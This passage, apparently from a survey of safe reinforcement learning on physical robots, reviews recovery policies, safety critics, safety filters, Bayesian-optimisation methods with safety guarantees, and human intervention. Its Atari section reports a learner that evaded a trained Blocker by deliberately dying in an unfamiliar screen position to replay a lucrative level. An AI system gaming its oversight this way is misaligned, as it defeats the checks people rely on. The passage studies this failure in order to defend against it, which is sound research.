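| Trigger set, no look-ahead | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
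| Trigger set, 0.16-second look-ahead | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| Trigger set, 0.32-second look-ahead | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| Strictest trigger set, 0.16-second look-ahead | 275 | 246,651 | 677 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

Looking further ahead prevented more falls and reduced the reward only slightly. Making the triggers more sensitive was a worse tradeoff. The strictest triggers, which halved the permitted sideways speed and roll rate, prevented fewer than a fifth of the falls and reduced the reward by more than half.

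The team trained three skills on the physical A1. The robot learned a gait that used 34% less energy than its standard trot in 45 minutes, and a catwalk with its feet 41% closer together in 29 minutes. It didn't fall in either session. In 28 minutes of practising balance on two legs, it fell fewer than five times and went from two consecutive hops to as many as four. The recovery controller was active about 20% of the time at the start of the energy-saving task and almost never by the end. In the balancing task, its share fell only from 82.5% to 67.5%.

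The physical robot couldn't run the look-ahead fast enough, so its recovery controller instead kept control for one second each time it took over. These results therefore support the trigger set and the recovery controller but provide little evidence about the look-ahead.

The task was also safer from the start than having an untrained network control the joints directly. A conventional controller computed the motor torques, and the policy adjusted only things like step rhythm and foot placement. For two-leg balancing, the policy had already trained in a simulator.

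Much of the knowledge about falling came from people and a simulator. The team chose the trigger set using a theory of when a robot can still catch itself, then adjusted it on the real A1 while running a random policy. They tuned the recovery controller in simulation. They also trained a neural network for recovery, but it worked less well on the real robot, perhaps because it had more parameters fitted to the simulator's errors. The fall counts cover the training sessions, not the earlier tuning.

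Recovery RL was the only comparison method that could practise on the physical robot without constant falls. In the first batch of catwalk practice, the robot did not fall under either system, but the recovery policy acted on 75.6% of steps under Recovery RL and 6.8% under the hand-set triggers. Most of the extra takeovers were evidently unnecessary. The comparison puts Recovery RL at a disadvantage, though, because its critic was trained on data from a simulated policy that deliberately caused falls, not on data from the physical robot.

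### Whose behaviour the critic learns from

A safety critic predicts what will happen if the robot keeps following a particular policy, so its training data can make it overestimate or underestimate the danger. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that a critic trained on data from an unsafe early policy can overestimate the danger of even a safe action, because unsafe actions followed it in the data. They therefore train the critic on data collected while it is already restricting the robot's actions.

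A very careful policy may produce too little data on risky actions to train a critic to judge them. In one example from *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a robot has to move a bag without spilling its contents. A safety policy may never grasp the bag, so a critic trained only on that policy's actions has no good basis for judging what happens when the task policy drags the bag across the table.

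The recovery policy also needs the right experience. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) examines failures in a simulated task where a cart balances a pole. In every failure, the safety policy had taken over, but too late. Its critics' estimates had differed sharply just before, which suggests that the policy had little training in those situations. One trained safety policy allowed no mistakes in three runs, while another allowed more than 25.

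*SAC-Loco* (2025) addresses both problems for a four-legged robot. It starts the robot in dangerous states, runs the safe policy and records whether the robot recovers. The critic learns from these results to predict whether this particular policy can still rescue the robot. The method suits a simulator, since nobody can repeatedly start a physical robot mid-stumble.

### Which policy gets the credit

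Suppose the task policy proposes a long stride, but the recovery policy makes the robot crouch instead, and the robot stays upright. If the learner records only the crouch and its result, it has no data on what proposing the stride led to, so the task policy may keep proposing it.

Recovery RL relabels the actions in the task policy's training data. If the task policy proposes a dangerously long stride and the recovery policy makes the robot crouch instead, the algorithm stores the proposed stride with the state and reward that followed the crouch. The task policy therefore trains as if the recovery policy were part of the environment, and learns that proposing a dangerous stride earns little reward. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed this relabelling in simulation, the task policy rarely succeeded.

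Relabelling works for soft actor-critic, which learns the value of actions from a replay buffer. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) point out that relabelling causes problems for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that learns from a fresh batch of the current policy's actions. PPO makes an action more likely when the reward that follows is higher than expected. When the recovery policy rescues the robot, PPO may make an action more or less likely even though it had nothing to do with the result.

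Their correction applies when the takeover depends only on the robot's state. In the states where the recovery policy always acts, changing the task policy makes no difference to what the robot does, so those steps should not directly change the task policy. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that the correct direction for improving it is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t \mathbf{1}[s_t \in \mathcal{R}]\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)\, G\Big],$$

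where $\theta$ stands for the task policy's weights, $J$ is the average total reward with both policies in use, and $G$ is the total reward in one episode. The term $\mathbf{1}[s_t \in \mathcal{R}]$ is 1 inside the safe region $\mathcal{R}$, where the task policy acts, and 0 outside it. Rewards and penalties during a rescue still count in $G$, so the task policy can learn to avoid the actions that led to one. The correction doesn't directly fit Recovery RL, whose takeovers depend on the proposed action as well as the state.

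SafeExplorer also starts with a small safe region and widens it during training. It trains the task policy to imitate the recovery policy's actions, but only those from successful rescues. All tests were in simulation, with ten runs for each of three robots: a flat two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, a four-legged Ant (unrelated to the physical Open Ant) and a Unitree Go1. The recovery policies were already trained, and the table shows how many falls occurred during that training.

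| Simulated robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Falls while training the recovery policy | Overall reduction in falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 168 | 21.3 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 | 2.0 times |
| Unitree Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 | 2.8 times |

The reductions would be 255, 43 and 21 times if the recovery policy's training were left out. Those larger figures are fair if many projects share one recovery policy, or if it can learn where falls do no damage. The last column applies to a team training everything on one physical robot. The Go1 would also need about 44 hours of movement for the main training alone, and Daneshmand and colleagues don't present the method as ready for hardware.

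The corrected formula explains only part of the improvement. When the team credited the task policy with the recovery policy's actions, the robots fell between 3.4 and 11 times as often as with the full method. But the correction alone gave HalfCheetah the lowest reward of any version tested. On the Ant, whose recovery policy often failed, imitating successful rescues made the biggest difference.

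A recovery policy can also do more harm than good. When trained with poor recovery policies, another simulated robot fell about three times as often as with plain PPO and failed to learn its task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend first testing a recovery policy on states from which the robot would otherwise fall. On hardware, that test risks some of the falls the policy is meant to prevent.

### Learning about failure without failing

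The main objection to safety critics, which also applies to early aborts, is that they need examples of failures before they can predict them. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that learning to be safe requires visiting unsafe states, and *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) calls this a fundamental obstacle to safe exploration.

The objection is correct that the knowledge has to come from somewhere, but that doesn't mean it has to come from the robot's own uncontrolled accidents.

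One alternative is to cause failures deliberately where they do little damage, as Thananjeyan and colleagues did with their obstacles. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a robot arm that learned to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling them. In 150 of the arm's 1,300 training recordings, someone deliberately spilled the sweets. This approach is suitable for spilled sweets and light bumps, but not for a heavy humanoid falling down stairs or an arm hitting a person.

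A team can sometimes train the critic on harmless events instead of real failures. In a second experiment with the surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues marked out an invisible zone that the arm had to avoid. The arm could cross the boundary as often as necessary to train the critic, without touching anything. A team could mark out a similar zone around a fragile object or a place where people stand, as long as it knows in advance where the danger is.

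The failures a critic learns from can also happen in a simulator or an easier version of the task. Srinivasan and colleagues trained a critic to predict falls while a simulated Minitaur walked at 0.3 metres per second, then used it while the robot learned to walk at 0.4. The robot fell in about 5% of attempts, a third as often as without the critic. Their proof that every later policy stays within the risk limit assumes that the critic is exact and that the earlier training covered every state and action that occurs later. A faster gait on a real floor is likely to break both assumptions.

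Another option is to describe failure instead of demonstrating it. Yang and colleagues do this by hand when they define their trigger set. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, use a large language model to turn a written description of unsafe states into a cost formula. They also use a dynamics model learned from recorded data to predict which apparently safe states lead to unsafe ones. Their method reduced violations in simulated tasks even when the recordings contained no failures.

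But the dynamics model, like any learned world model, can be wrong about unfamiliar situations. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives an example in which a learned model predicts that the robot will jump instantly from the edge of failure to a safe state. A safety system that relies on such predictions can miss even kinds of failure it has encountered before. A written description of what counts as a failure doesn't make the model's predictions more accurate.

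Several methods therefore treat unfamiliar actions as dangerous. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains a critic to overestimate risk and proves a limit on the probability of failure throughout training. In its experiments, failures still occurred with the threshold set to zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early on. *SEVI* (2026), a method for training physical robots, measures the critic's uncertainty separately. Its recovery policy takes over if the predicted risk is high or the critic has too little data for a reliable prediction. That policy learns in advance from demonstrations of people correcting the robot, because trying out recoveries close to failure could cause damage.

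*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) goes further and learns only from a policy that already stays within a known safe set of states. This policy need not be good at the task, but the paper acknowledges that ensuring it is safe can be hard.

When nobody can stage the failure or describe it in advance, this kind of caution is the best reply to the objection. It works only if the robot has a safe action available when the critic's estimate is uncertain. As with the emergency stop, that is harder to arrange for a walking robot in mid-stride than for an arm on a bench. Caution can also block learning, as early aborts did, because every new skill begins with actions missing from the critic's training data, so someone still has to decide which of those actions are worth the risk.

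## Filters that correct unsafe actions, and exploration with guarantees

A recovery policy replaces the task policy's action with its own. A *safety filter* interferes less. It checks each proposed action against a limit and, if the action would break the limit, changes it just enough to comply. Some filters come with a proof that the robot will stay within the limit while it learns, as do several methods that start with a controller known to be safe and explore outward from it. On hardware, these guarantees depend on how accurate the proofs' assumptions about the robot are.

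### The smallest correction

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, put a *safety layer* between the policy and the motors. It handles quantities that the robot can measure and must keep below a limit, such as a joint angle or a temperature. A small neural network learns how strongly each part of the action affects the quantity in the current state, which gives the prediction

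$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^{\top} a.$$

Here $c(s)$ is the quantity's current value, $c(s')$ is its value one step later, $a$ is the action and $g(s)$ is the network's output, one sensitivity for each motor. The sensitivities can depend on the state in complicated ways, but the prediction is always linear in the action.

That makes it easy to find the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed. If $C$ is the limit and $a_{\text{prop}}$ the proposal, the answer is

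$$a^* = a_{\text{prop}} - \lambda\, g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{c(s) + g(s)^{\top} a_{\text{prop}} - C}{g(s)^{\top} g(s)}\right).$$

Suppose a robot has one motor, the predicted value is $0.5 + 2a$ and the limit is 1. The policy proposes 0.6, so the prediction is 1.7, which is 0.7 too high. Then $\lambda$ is 0.7 divided by 4, or 0.175, and the filter lowers the action by twice that amount, to 0.25. The new prediction is exactly 1. If the policy had proposed 0.2, the prediction would have been 0.9 and the filter would have left the action unchanged. With several motors, the filter mostly adjusts the ones that affect the predicted value most.

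The formula assumes that the robot is about to break at most one limit at a time. Dalal and colleagues consider this reasonable for avoiding obstacles, since one obstacle is usually nearest.

They tested the layer on four simulated tasks, in which a ball chased a target inside a box or a spaceship steered between walls. No run with the layer broke a limit. Using penalties for approaching the boundary instead still left many violations, at every starting distance the team tried. The layer also sped up learning. In the spaceship tasks, the ship learned only with the layer, because otherwise it hit a wall, which ended the attempt before it could find its target.

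The count of zero violations covers only the test episodes run after each training episode. It leaves out the 1,000 episodes of random actions used to train the sensitivity network for each task. Those episodes ended whenever the ball or ship crossed a boundary. Dalal and colleagues reply that an industrial system often has old logs to learn from and a conservative backup controller that steps in near the limit. A new robot usually has no such logs, so someone would have to collect them within a boundary set well inside the dangerous one.

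Choosing that data also takes some care. When the team held one random action for a whole episode instead of drawing a new one at each step, the network's predictions became more accurate but the filter protected less well. A low prediction error is therefore weak evidence that a filter is safe.

### Slowing down before the limit

The safety layer's prediction implies that an action of zero leaves the quantity unchanged. That is true of the ball, whose velocity the policy sets directly, but not of the spaceship, which keeps drifting with its engines off. Dalal and colleagues accounted for momentum by starting the corrections 0.05 units from each wall in a corridor 1 unit wide. This was enough in their simulation, but a faster or heavier vehicle would need a larger margin.

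A *control barrier function* builds the early start into the rule. It is a function $h(s)$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. The filter allows an action only if

$$h(s') \ge (1-\alpha)\, h(s),$$

where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. The robot may use up at most a fraction $\alpha$ of its remaining margin in one step. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives the safety layer's rule, which only forbids crossing the limit by the next step.

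For example, suppose a slow wheeled robot acts 20 times a second, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $h$ equal to its distance from a wall. At 50 centimetres it can move at most 5 centimetres closer in one step, which is a top speed of 1 metre per second. At 10 centimetres it can move at most 1 centimetre closer, so its top speed falls to 0.2 metres per second. The robot slows as it approaches and never reaches the wall.

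This works if the robot can change speed almost instantly. For a robot with momentum, the barrier also has to include the braking distance:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the wall, $v$ the speed towards it and $b$ the strongest braking available. At 1 metre per second, a robot that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 centimetres to stop. If it is 20 centimetres from the wall, it hasn't hit anything yet, but $h$ is already −5 centimetres and a collision is unavoidable. A walking robot is harder still, because no such simple formula says whether it can catch itself after a stumble.

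The filter also has to predict $s'$. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2022) note in *GoSafeOpt* that control barrier functions and similar filters need a model of how the system moves, either supplied by an engineer or learned by the robot. This model can be much smaller than a simulator; for the wheeled robot, it might be one equation and a measured braking strength. But it has to be reliable before the first risky action, when a robot training from scratch has the least data.

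### Keeping a stop in reserve

A *shield* allows an action only if the robot can still stop safely afterwards. Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2024), in *Human-Robot Gym*, describe one for robot arms that work next to people.

One action from the policy may last 200 milliseconds, long enough for a person to put a hand in the arm's path. The shield divides the action into short steps, for example 25. Before each step, it plans a braking manoeuvre that would stop the arm immediately after that step. It then works out every place the arm could occupy, and every place the person's body could reach, before the arm has stopped. If the two regions don't overlap, the arm takes the step. Otherwise, it follows the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

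The proof is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which is safe, and takes a step only if a braking manoeuvre has been verified to follow it. A verified way to stop is therefore always available, whatever actions the policy chooses.

Short steps make this much less restrictive. Suppose a hand can move at 2 metres per second. It covers 40 centimetres in 200 milliseconds, but only 1.6 centimetres in 8 milliseconds. A shield that checked once per action would have to add 40 centimetres to the gap it keeps for braking, and the arm could hardly work beside anyone.

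An arm that stops before every contact also can't hand someone a tool. For such tasks, the shield has a second mode that slows the arm to 5 millimetres per second before allowing contact. In both modes, the arm runs at full speed when the check finds no possible collision.

Of the three kinds of filter, the shield requires the most knowledge in advance. It needs the arm's braking manoeuvre, a bound on how fast people can move, and measurements of where their bodies are. In Human-Robot Gym, a simulator supplies those measurements, and the people's movements are replayed from motion-capture recordings. Experiments there test the shield's logic, but not whether a camera can find a hand behind a toolbox. As with the emergency stop, halting is safe for an arm but not for a humanoid in mid-stride.

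### Expanding outward from a safe setting

The filters above check one action at a time, while *SafeOpt* evaluates complete controller settings. Each trial runs the robot with one setting from start to finish, and the algorithm tries only settings that, based on past results, are safe with high probability. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) used this method to tune the controller of a four-rotor drone.

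After each trial, the program records the safety margin, meaning how far the robot stayed inside its limit at the worst moment. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that estimates a function from a few measurements, then predicts the margin for untried settings and says how uncertain each prediction is. For a setting $\theta$, the program uses the pessimistic estimate

$$l(\theta) = \mu(\theta) - \beta\,\sigma(\theta),$$

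where $\mu$ is the predicted margin, $\sigma$ its uncertainty and $\beta$ a number that sets the degree of caution. It accepts a new setting $\theta$ as safe if some setting $\theta'$ that it already considers safe satisfies

$$l(\theta') - L\,\lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert \ge 0.$$

The constant $L$ is the fastest rate at which the margin can change as the setting changes.

Suppose a team is tuning the stiffness of a joint, which must stay within a certain angle of its target. A stiffness of 40 leaves a margin of at least 6 degrees, and changing the stiffness by one unit changes the margin by at most 2 degrees. Every stiffness from 37 to 43 is then safe to try. If a trial at 43 shows a margin of at least 4 degrees, the safe range extends to 45. The steps get shorter as the margin shrinks, so the search slows down near the limit.

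Within the safe range, the program considers settings that might perform best or might extend the range, and tests the one whose result is most uncertain. According to *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, the original algorithm defined safety as performance staying above a critical value. That definition doesn't suit a robot whose fastest gait is also the one closest to a fall. GoSafeOpt, the method of Sukhija and colleagues, uses a separate function for each safety limit.

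The guarantee requires at least one setting known to be safe. It also assumes that results change gradually between settings, at no more than a known rate, and that measurement errors are independent from trial to trial and rarely extreme. The assumption about the rate of change is the hardest to check. If one unit of stiffness could change the margin by 4 degrees instead of 2, the trial at 43 might have overshot the limit by 6 degrees even though the program would have classed it as safe.

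### Safe settings beyond a gap

If two regions of settings are safe and everything between them is dangerous, SafeOpt stays in the region where it started, even if the best setting is in the other. Sukhija and colleagues found safe regions separated in this way when tuning the controller of a Franka Panda, a robot arm with seven joints.

GoSafeOpt crosses the gap by preparing backup settings. While it explores the first safe range, it stores every state the robot passes through, along with the setting in use at the time. If a setting kept the robot safe from some state onwards, it will do so again from the same state, however the robot got there, so the stored setting can serve as a backup whenever the robot reaches that state.

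Once the program has exhausted the first range, it tries a setting that may be unsafe and monitors the robot's state. It switches to a stored backup as soon as it can no longer guarantee that the robot will be safe at the next measurement. If the trial finishes without a switch, the program treats the new setting as safe and continues searching outward from there. Otherwise, it records that the setting failed and doesn't try it again.

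This adds two assumptions. The first is that the robot can't move further than a known distance between measurements, a bound that Sukhija and colleagues admit can be hard to estimate. The second is that each limit applies to the worst moment of a trial, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle. A limit on total damage wouldn't work, because the robot could stay under it both before and after the switch but exceed it over the whole trial.

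On the Franka arm, GoSafeOpt found considerably better settings than SafeOpt did.

### Tuning a quadruped

Widmer, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization*, applied GoSafeOpt to a Unitree Go1 robot. A conventional controller already planned the robot's steps and calculated the torques, but friction and motor behaviour missing from its equations made the legs stray from the plan. Stiffness and damping terms corrected the difference, as in the motor controllers of earlier projects, and GoSafeOpt tuned the six gains in these terms.

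A trial counted as unsafe if the joints strayed from their planned angles and speeds by more than a set amount at any moment. Starting from rough, hand-tuned gains, the algorithm found good ones for a trot and then a crawl in 50 learning steps, with no unsafe trial on the real robot. It takes the gait as an input, so results from one gait inform its predictions for others. It also proposed reasonable gains for two gaits it had never practised, a flying trot and a pronk.

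No neural-network policy described so far learned on hardware with a guarantee like this, but the two problems are very different. Six gains with ten possible values each give a million combinations, and because the function is smooth, the program can judge most of them without a trial. A policy network has thousands of weights or more, and a tiny change to several of them can alter the robot's behaviour completely. The Go1 result shows that a team can tune a working controller safely on a physical robot. It is weak evidence that a robot could safely learn to walk from random weights, because it would not have the first requirement, a setting known to be safe.

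### A budget and a cautious fallback

Two methods from 2026 try to bring this kind of guarantee to neural-network policies. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) replaces the safe starting setting with a safe starting policy. This policy can be slow and overly cautious, as long as it stays within the limit, and it remains available as a fallback throughout training.

Their algorithm, SOOPER, gives each episode a budget $d$ for harm. Before each action, it checks whether

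$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t, a_t) < d,$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the harm so far in the episode, and $Q$ is the predicted harm of taking the proposed action and then handing over to the fallback for good. If the sum is too high, the fallback takes over at once. The predictions come from a group of networks that have learned how the robot moves. Wherever the networks disagree, $Q$ includes an extra charge, so unfamiliar actions look more harmful than familiar ones.

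Suppose the budget is 10, the robot has used 4 and discounting is negligible. A familiar action with a predicted harm of 5 brings the total to 9, so the robot carries it out. An unfamiliar action with the same predicted harm might also get a penalty of 2 for disagreement, which brings the total to 11, so the fallback acts instead. Unlike the safety critics of the previous section, which compare each action with a fixed threshold, this check allows a robot that has done no harm so far to take more risk than one that has nearly used up its budget.

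The new policy trains inside the learned model. Each imagined episode ends when the fallback would have taken over, with a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of what the fallback would earn from there. The policy therefore learns to avoid the takeover whenever it can do better on its own. In simulation, the fallback took over less often as training went on.

A fallback that only brakes also kept a simulated robot within its limit, but the robot learned more slowly than with a fallback that used some knowledge of the task.

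Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected harm stays within the budget in every training episode. The proof assumes that the fallback is safe on the true system, that the robot's motion is smooth with known bounds, and that the networks' range of uncertainty contains the truth. Because the budget limits only expected harm, the actual harm in a single episode can still exceed it.

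SOOPER was tested on a fast remote-controlled car that made 60 decisions a second and had to reach a point behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the car's reward rose to roughly twice the fallback's, and the measured cost stayed within the budget. The fallback had learned to drive in a physics simulator. In a second experiment, the fallback learned from about ten minutes of driving recorded on the real car, but the simulator-trained policy was controlling the car during those recordings.

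The cost was the car's kinetic energy when it hit a tyre, plus a penalty for leaving the arena. Because energy rises with the square of speed, one collision at 2 metres per second adds as much cost as four at 1 metre per second. This is a sensible measure of damage to a small car, but the car can hit tyres and still stay within the budget. Wendl and colleagues report the accumulated cost instead of the number of collisions.

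### Planning for several possible robots

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents SBSRL, an algorithm that draws several models of how the robot might move, all consistent with the data so far. It accepts a policy only if the predicted harm stays below the budget in every model, and it uses no fallback during the episode. If the car would clear the tyres in four models but clip one in the fifth, the policy has to change. As data accumulates, the models become more alike and the policy can take a more direct route.

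The algorithm also requires each policy to visit enough uncertain states to improve the models. Exploration ends when no safe policy can meet this requirement, because there is little left to learn.

The safety proof needs enough models for at least one to be close to the real robot. For models drawn from a Gaussian process, the required number is roughly

$$M \approx \ln(1/\delta)\; \exp\!\Big(n\big(\tfrac12 B^2 + \phi\big)\Big),$$

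where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that none is close enough, $n$ is the number of quantities describing the robot's state, $B$ bounds how far the real robot departs from the initial model, and $\phi$ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. With seven quantities, $B = 2$ and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 3.6 million models even if $\phi$ is zero. Vignola and colleagues used 30 in their simulated tests and stayed within the budget, which suggests that the bound is far more cautious than it needs to be on such tasks.

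On hardware, they replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks, and they say the proof does not cover this version. They pretrained the networks on 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but mediocre policy, then trained the same type of car in three runs of 75 episodes each. The cost budget of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres, and the average cost stayed below it throughout. A version that planned with the networks' average prediction had higher costs.

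An average over three runs can hide a bad one, since costs of 5, 5 and 30 average 13.3. The comparison still suggests that accounting for the networks' disagreement makes a difference on a real machine. Both car experiments depended on a policy that could already drive, and Vignola and colleagues' method still needs someone to reset the car between episodes.

### How guarantees fail

A safety proof applies only if the real robot satisfies its assumptions, and the most direct way for them to fail is a wrong model. If a filter assumes braking of 2 metres per second squared but a polished floor allows only 1, the stopping distance from 1 metre per second is 50 centimetres instead of 25. The filter will then approve actions that end in a collision.

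Researchers also relax the assumptions, usually for good reasons. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) sets the caution factor $\beta$ to 3 in its experiments instead of using the value from its theorem, because 3 is safe in practice and allows more efficient exploration. That may well be the right choice, but the evidence for safety then comes from the experiments rather than the theorem.

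A model that is accurate at first can also become inaccurate over time. Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2024), in *Event-triggered safe Bayesian optimization on quadcopters*, show that safe settings can become unsafe as a system wears or its operation changes, and that standard methods can then fail. Their algorithm monitors the measured costs for signs of such a change and adapts. The problem is especially likely in long training runs on hardware, where gears and feet wear down within hours.

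Some methods tolerate moderate errors. Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER in simulation by randomly disturbing every action by up to 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1. SOOPER stayed within its budget on every task, even though the fallback had trained without disturbances. They attribute this to a sufficiently cautious fallback, so an optimistic one would probably not have given the same protection.

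Delays cause a different error, because a filter may judge an action using a state the robot has already left. A car travelling at 3 metres per second covers 5 centimetres between decisions at 60 per second. If its position reading is three decisions old, the car is 15 centimetres closer to the tyre than the program's data show. Vignola and colleagues reduced this problem by giving their networks the last five measurements. If a shield relies on a camera image that is 100 milliseconds old, a moving hand could be 20 centimetres from its recorded position. Engineers can widen the safety margin to cover a known delay, but the safety proof no longer holds if the delay varies unexpectedly.

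Sometimes no available action is safe. Suppose that a slip has pushed a quantity to 1.5 when its limit is 1, and that the predicted next value is $1.5 + 0.2a$. The safety layer's formula gives an action of −2.5, but if the motor accepts only values from −1 to 1, the strongest correction brings the quantity down only to 1.3. Limits can also conflict. A robot told to stay 30 centimetres from the wall and 50 from any person cannot do both in a 70-centimetre gap between the two. Someone has to decide in advance which limit to relax, because the safety layer's formula corrects for only one limit at a time and cannot resolve the conflict. Obeying a limit can also cause an accident, as it did when the triggers protecting the HoneyBadger's joints made it fall.

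The last kind of failure can happen even when the model and sensors are accurate, because every method here enforces only the limits that somebody wrote down. Widmer and colleagues' algorithm checks whether the Go1's joints follow their plan, which they can do even as the robot walks off the top of a staircase. The race car's cost function covers only the tyres and the edge of the arena, so if a person stepped into the arena, hitting their foot would add no cost.

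## Human intervention during training

In an *intervention*, a person watching the training takes control from the policy. This lets them react to a danger that no safety filter covers, such as a foot in the race car's arena. Robot arms now often train with an operator standing by, though usually to speed up learning rather than for safety. An operator who shows the robot how to get out of a mistake can save it hours of trial and error.

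### Taking over and handing back

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system for training robot arms. Several later projects build on it. An operator watches while the policy controls the arm. If the arm is going wrong, the operator moves it with a SpaceMouse, a knob they can push and twist in any direction, and their commands replace the policy's. They can step in several times during one attempt. When they let go, the policy continues from wherever the arm is.

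The program stores this experience in two replay buffers. One receives every step, whether the policy or the operator was in control. The other starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and then receives only the steps that the operator controlled. Half of each training batch comes from each buffer, so training uses corrections far more often than it would if all steps were sampled equally. If the shared buffer holds 30,000 steps and the smaller one 5,000, each correction is drawn seven times as often as a step the policy took.

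HIL-SERL learns from human corrections through reinforcement learning rather than simply copying them. It uses an algorithm related to soft actor-critic, whose critic can learn from any action, whether the human or the policy chose it. If a correction led to reward, the critic assigns it a high value and the policy shifts towards it. If a different action later proves quicker, the policy can shift to that instead.

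Luo and colleagues give two reasons for an operator to take control. The arm may be heading for a state it can't recover from, or it may be stuck in a habit that would take a long time to unlearn. Taking control protects the equipment in the first case and speeds up learning in the second. To show that operators protect a robot, a team would have to count accidents with and without them. Most papers instead report the success rate, the training time and the share of steps under human control. That share measures how much the operator worked but not how dangerous the training was, since it could be low because the robot behaved well or because the operator was too slow to prevent accidents.

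### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) counted the accidents, although they used Atari games instead of robots. They tested whether a program could learn a game without a single catastrophe, meaning an outcome that the overseer finds unacceptable even at the start of training. The catastrophes were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

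A person watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours and checked every action before it took effect. If an action was catastrophic, the person substituted a safe one and penalized the learner. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions. It replaced the person and checked every action for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game back at full speed.

Without human oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each of the three games, Pong, Space Invaders and Road Runner. Oversight prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, and the learner still played well. In Road Runner, it reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

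An early version of the Road Runner Blocker failed badly. A player who dies at the right moment can repeat the first level, which can earn more points than struggling with the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found another way, running to the top right corner of the screen and waiting for the Coyote to kill it. This position looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training images. The team spent 20 minutes correcting labelling mistakes and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. But the problem is general, because a learner that gains reward from a forbidden outcome will keep finding cases that its blocker was not trained on.

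Saunders and colleagues found that penalising catastrophes heavily without blocking them did not stop the learner from causing them. Even after mastering Pong, it attempted about one catastrophe per hundred episodes, and the rate dropped only when the team stopped the network from learning. They think the network forgets to avoid catastrophes as it keeps updating, and has to cause more of them to relearn. A robot that has stopped making dangerous movements may therefore start again, so its protection should stay in place throughout training.

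The team also estimated the labour. The time $C$ that a person spends overseeing is

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. A learner that already avoided most catastrophes would attempt one only every 100,000 frames, and the same calculation gives 110 days. The more careful the learner, the longer it takes to collect examples for its guard.

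Robots need far fewer training steps than agents that learn Atari games, so one person can watch a whole training run. But that person can't check each action before the robot takes it. The A1 robot learned to walk in 20,000 steps, which took 17 minutes. Judging every step at 0.8 seconds each would take 4.4 hours, and the robot's movements can't be slowed down to allow for that. The operator has to watch the movement as a whole and intervene once it starts to go wrong.

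### What HIL-SERL learned

HIL-SERL, published in *Science Robotics* in 2025, trained robots to assemble parts of a computer, an IKEA shelf and a car dashboard, using one or two arms. The robots also learned to hand an object from one arm to the other, fit a rubber timing belt over two pulleys, flip an object in a pan and whip a block out of a Jenga tower.

A classifier checks camera images and gives a reward of 1 if the task is finished and 0 otherwise. Collecting its training images takes about five minutes. The training times in the table include resets, pauses and computing. For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained a network to copy the operator's actions with HG-DAgger, a method that collects corrections in the same way but uses no reward. This network was trained with the same number of attempts and roughly as many interventions as in reinforcement learning. For the Jenga and pan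 tasks, the comparison network instead copied only demonstrations recorded beforehand.

| Task | HIL-SERL training (hours) | Success, copying | Seconds per attempt, copying | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card into slot | 1.5 | 29% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Solid-state drive into motherboard | 1 | 79% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Pick up and insert USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Cable into clip | 1.25 | 95% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
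| Shelf, side panel 1 | 2 | 77% | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Shelf, side panel 2 | 1.75 | 79% | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Shelf, top panel | 1 | 35% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Car dashboard | 2 | 41% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Handover between arms | 2.5 | 79% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
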